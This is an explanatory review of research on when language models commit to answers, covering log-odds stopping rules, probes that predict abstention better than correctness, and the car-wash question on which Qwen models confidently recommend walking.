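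Eight cases can't establish such a rule, even though the difference is large. Their median lead was 14 tokens, so one or two early-settling errors have a noticeable effect on the mean. A more serious problem is that when the two sums are close, the model is probably both more likely to be wrong and slower to settle, so the delay may come from the difficulty of the question. To check this, researchers would have to compare right and wrong verdicts on equally close sums, and eight errors are too few for that. The stricter rerun doesn't help, because the model got every comparison right. The eight errors are also mistakes in calculation, which may settle differently from invented facts.

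### Visible only in hindsight

Two of the three conditions for commitment depend on later tokens. At token 4 of the invented example, a program can check the margin, but it can't yet determine that the model will end on "yes" or that "no" will lead again at token 5. It can find the point of commitment only after the model has written the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a rule that uses only the information available at the time. It stops at the first token where the log-odds are at least 2 in absolute value and the last three available readings favour the same verdict. The verdict at that token matched the model's final one in only 51 to 52% of responses on the even-or-odd task, about as often as a coin toss would, and in 95% on the comparison task.

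The failure is stronger evidence against this rule than against online detection in general. On average, the rule stopped less than one token after the start of the response. The first reading has no earlier readings to be compared with, so a large margin is enough to trigger a stop. In the invented example, the rule would stop at token 1 and predict "no". On the even-or-odd task, the model evidently leaned strongly towards one verdict before it had done any of the calculation, and this lean was almost useless for predicting the verdict it would reach. A probability of 88% at that stage is therefore not evidence that the model has worked anything out.

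Rules fitted to each condition did much better. In the stricter rerun, Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on some responses and tested them on 19 to 29 others per condition. The predicted verdict matched the eventual one in 90 to 100% of cases, though even a perfect rule would predict only what the model will say. The required margin varied from 1 to 8, and the rules could stop only after 35 to 75% of the text before the verdict. A program can tell when it has reached that point only because the template's length is nearly fixed. Free-form reasoning has no such fixed length, which is part of why the stopping rules based on repeated answers did so poorly.

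### Standing by an answer

A model can also commit to an answer it has already given, by choosing to stand by it when it has the option to withdraw it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether the internal state after an answer is more closely related to that choice or to whether the answer is right. The experiment had two phases:

1. The model answered a multiple-choice question. In a separate request, it rated how likely its answer was to be correct. Neither request mentioned any chance to withdraw the answer.
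2. The model saw the question and its answer again, and chose either to show the answer to a user or to abstain, which meant saying "I don't know".

Gemma 3 27B answered 2,000 factual questions with four options each. It was right on 53.8%, and when then offered the chance to abstain, it did so on 68.1%. Kumaran recorded the model's internal state at the token just after its answer, before that offer. One trained probe used this state to predict whether the answer was correct, and another to predict whether the model would abstain. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of at most 0.64, while the abstention probe reached 0.95. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 0.66 and 0.94.

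Kumaran also measured how much of the variation in each probe's output its own target explained. The measure, partial eta squared, compares the variation due to one factor with the variation left over once the analysis has accounted for all the factors:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared deviations. At layer 32 of Gemma 3, the later decision explained 58.4% of the variation in the decision probe's readings, while correctness explained only 3.4% of the variation in the correctness probe's. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so moving the state along one barely changes the other probe's reading.

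The comparison is uneven. The same network makes the later decision from much the same text, so a good probe could in principle predict that decision almost perfectly. Correctness also depends on the world, and no probe can detect an error if the network represents the false claim just as it does a fact. The two variance figures come from different probes, so their ratio largely repeats the difference in AUROC. The low score for correctness is still informative on its own, because it is barely above the 0.62 that the probability of the chosen option gives for the same model, once that probability is adjusted to match the model's accuracy.

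Another of Kumaran's tests gives stronger evidence that commitment contains something besides an estimate of truth. For four models on two sets of questions, Kumaran took each model's stated confidence and removed the part predictable from the probability of its answer. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from the answer's probability the part predictable from stated confidence, the remainder predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

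Whether a model stands by its answer also depends on how the request describes the risk. The standard request warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the factual questions with this warning and 35% without it, although its answers were the same.

### Walking to the car wash

On some questions, a model commits to the same wrong answer nearly every time. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to get a car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo collected 210 responses under five sets of instructions, half of them with extended thinking turned on. The model recommended walking in 194, driving in 10 and neither in 6, so 95% of the answers it committed to were wrong.

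Extended thinking barely helped. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model still recommended walking in 85 to 100% of sampled responses, depending on the instructions. Nine of the ten right answers came with thinking turned on, but those were nine out of 105 responses. In a first run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, error rates with thinking were lower, at 45 to 95%, mostly because responses that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer did not count as wrong.

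When one set of instructions made the model describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it recommended walking every time, with or without thinking. In an earlier experiment on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same format raised accuracy from 0 to 85% (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). A fixed order of reasoning can apparently help a model take the missing fact into account, or just give it a place to state the answer it was already likely to give.

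Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strong that preference is before any reasoning. They took the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" immediately after several versions of the question. The average was 4.7 in favour of walking for Qwen3-8B, a probability of about 99%, and 13.8 for Qwen3-4B. Both are far above the margin of 2 that Zhang and colleagues required, and both favour the wrong answer.

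The need for the car did affect the models' answers. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is nearby. The need to bring the car lowered Qwen3-8B's log-odds for walking by an average of 4.9, but at short distances this was not enough to overcome the preference for walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) likewise attributes the error to the stated distance outweighing the unstated need for the car. In this respect, the error resembles confident errors in short factual answers, where a model gives a wrong answer although it can produce the right one.

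Jo also looked for the preference inside the model during its response, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Given the states from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and for 5 of 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated text it answered "walk" 17% of the time. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

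The five cases also give reason to doubt the oracle. If it reads the model's current preference, it should usually answer "drive" when the model is about to write "drive". It may instead be detecting how strongly the question suggests walking. Its answers also depended heavily on how it was asked. Jo gave the oracle material that included the model's written recommendation to walk. The oracle recovered that recommendation in 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question about the model's answer, and in 11 when the question named both options.

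### How often the committed answer was right

The three experiments define commitment differently, but in each one we can compare the accuracy of committed answers with overall accuracy. The figure for Gemma 3 comes from its abstention rates of 62.2% on right answers and 75.1% on wrong ones.

| Task and model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of committed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
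| Comparing two sums, Qwen3-4B | 84% | 87% |
| Factual questions, Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 64% |
| Car wash, Qwen3-8B | 5% | 5% |

In these experiments, the answers a model has committed to are correct anywhere from 5 to 100% of the time, which is never more than about ten points above its overall accuracy. Most of the variation comes from how well the model does on that kind of question. A stable preference shows what the model will say or stand by, but it is evidence that the answer is true only to the extent that the model's preferences match the facts, which a user can't judge from the preference itself.

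A model may strongly prefer the right answer without relying on the fact that makes it right. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash in all six versions of Li and colleagues' question. But its log-odds changed with distance in much the same way as those of the models that got it wrong, and it only weakly favoured walking to a coffee shop ten metres away. It chose correctly largely because it was more inclined to drive in general.

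To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which changing one fact, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reverses the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time when the hidden requirement applied. When the changed fact removed the requirement, the model in 18% of responses still chose as if it applied, compared with 10% for human raters.
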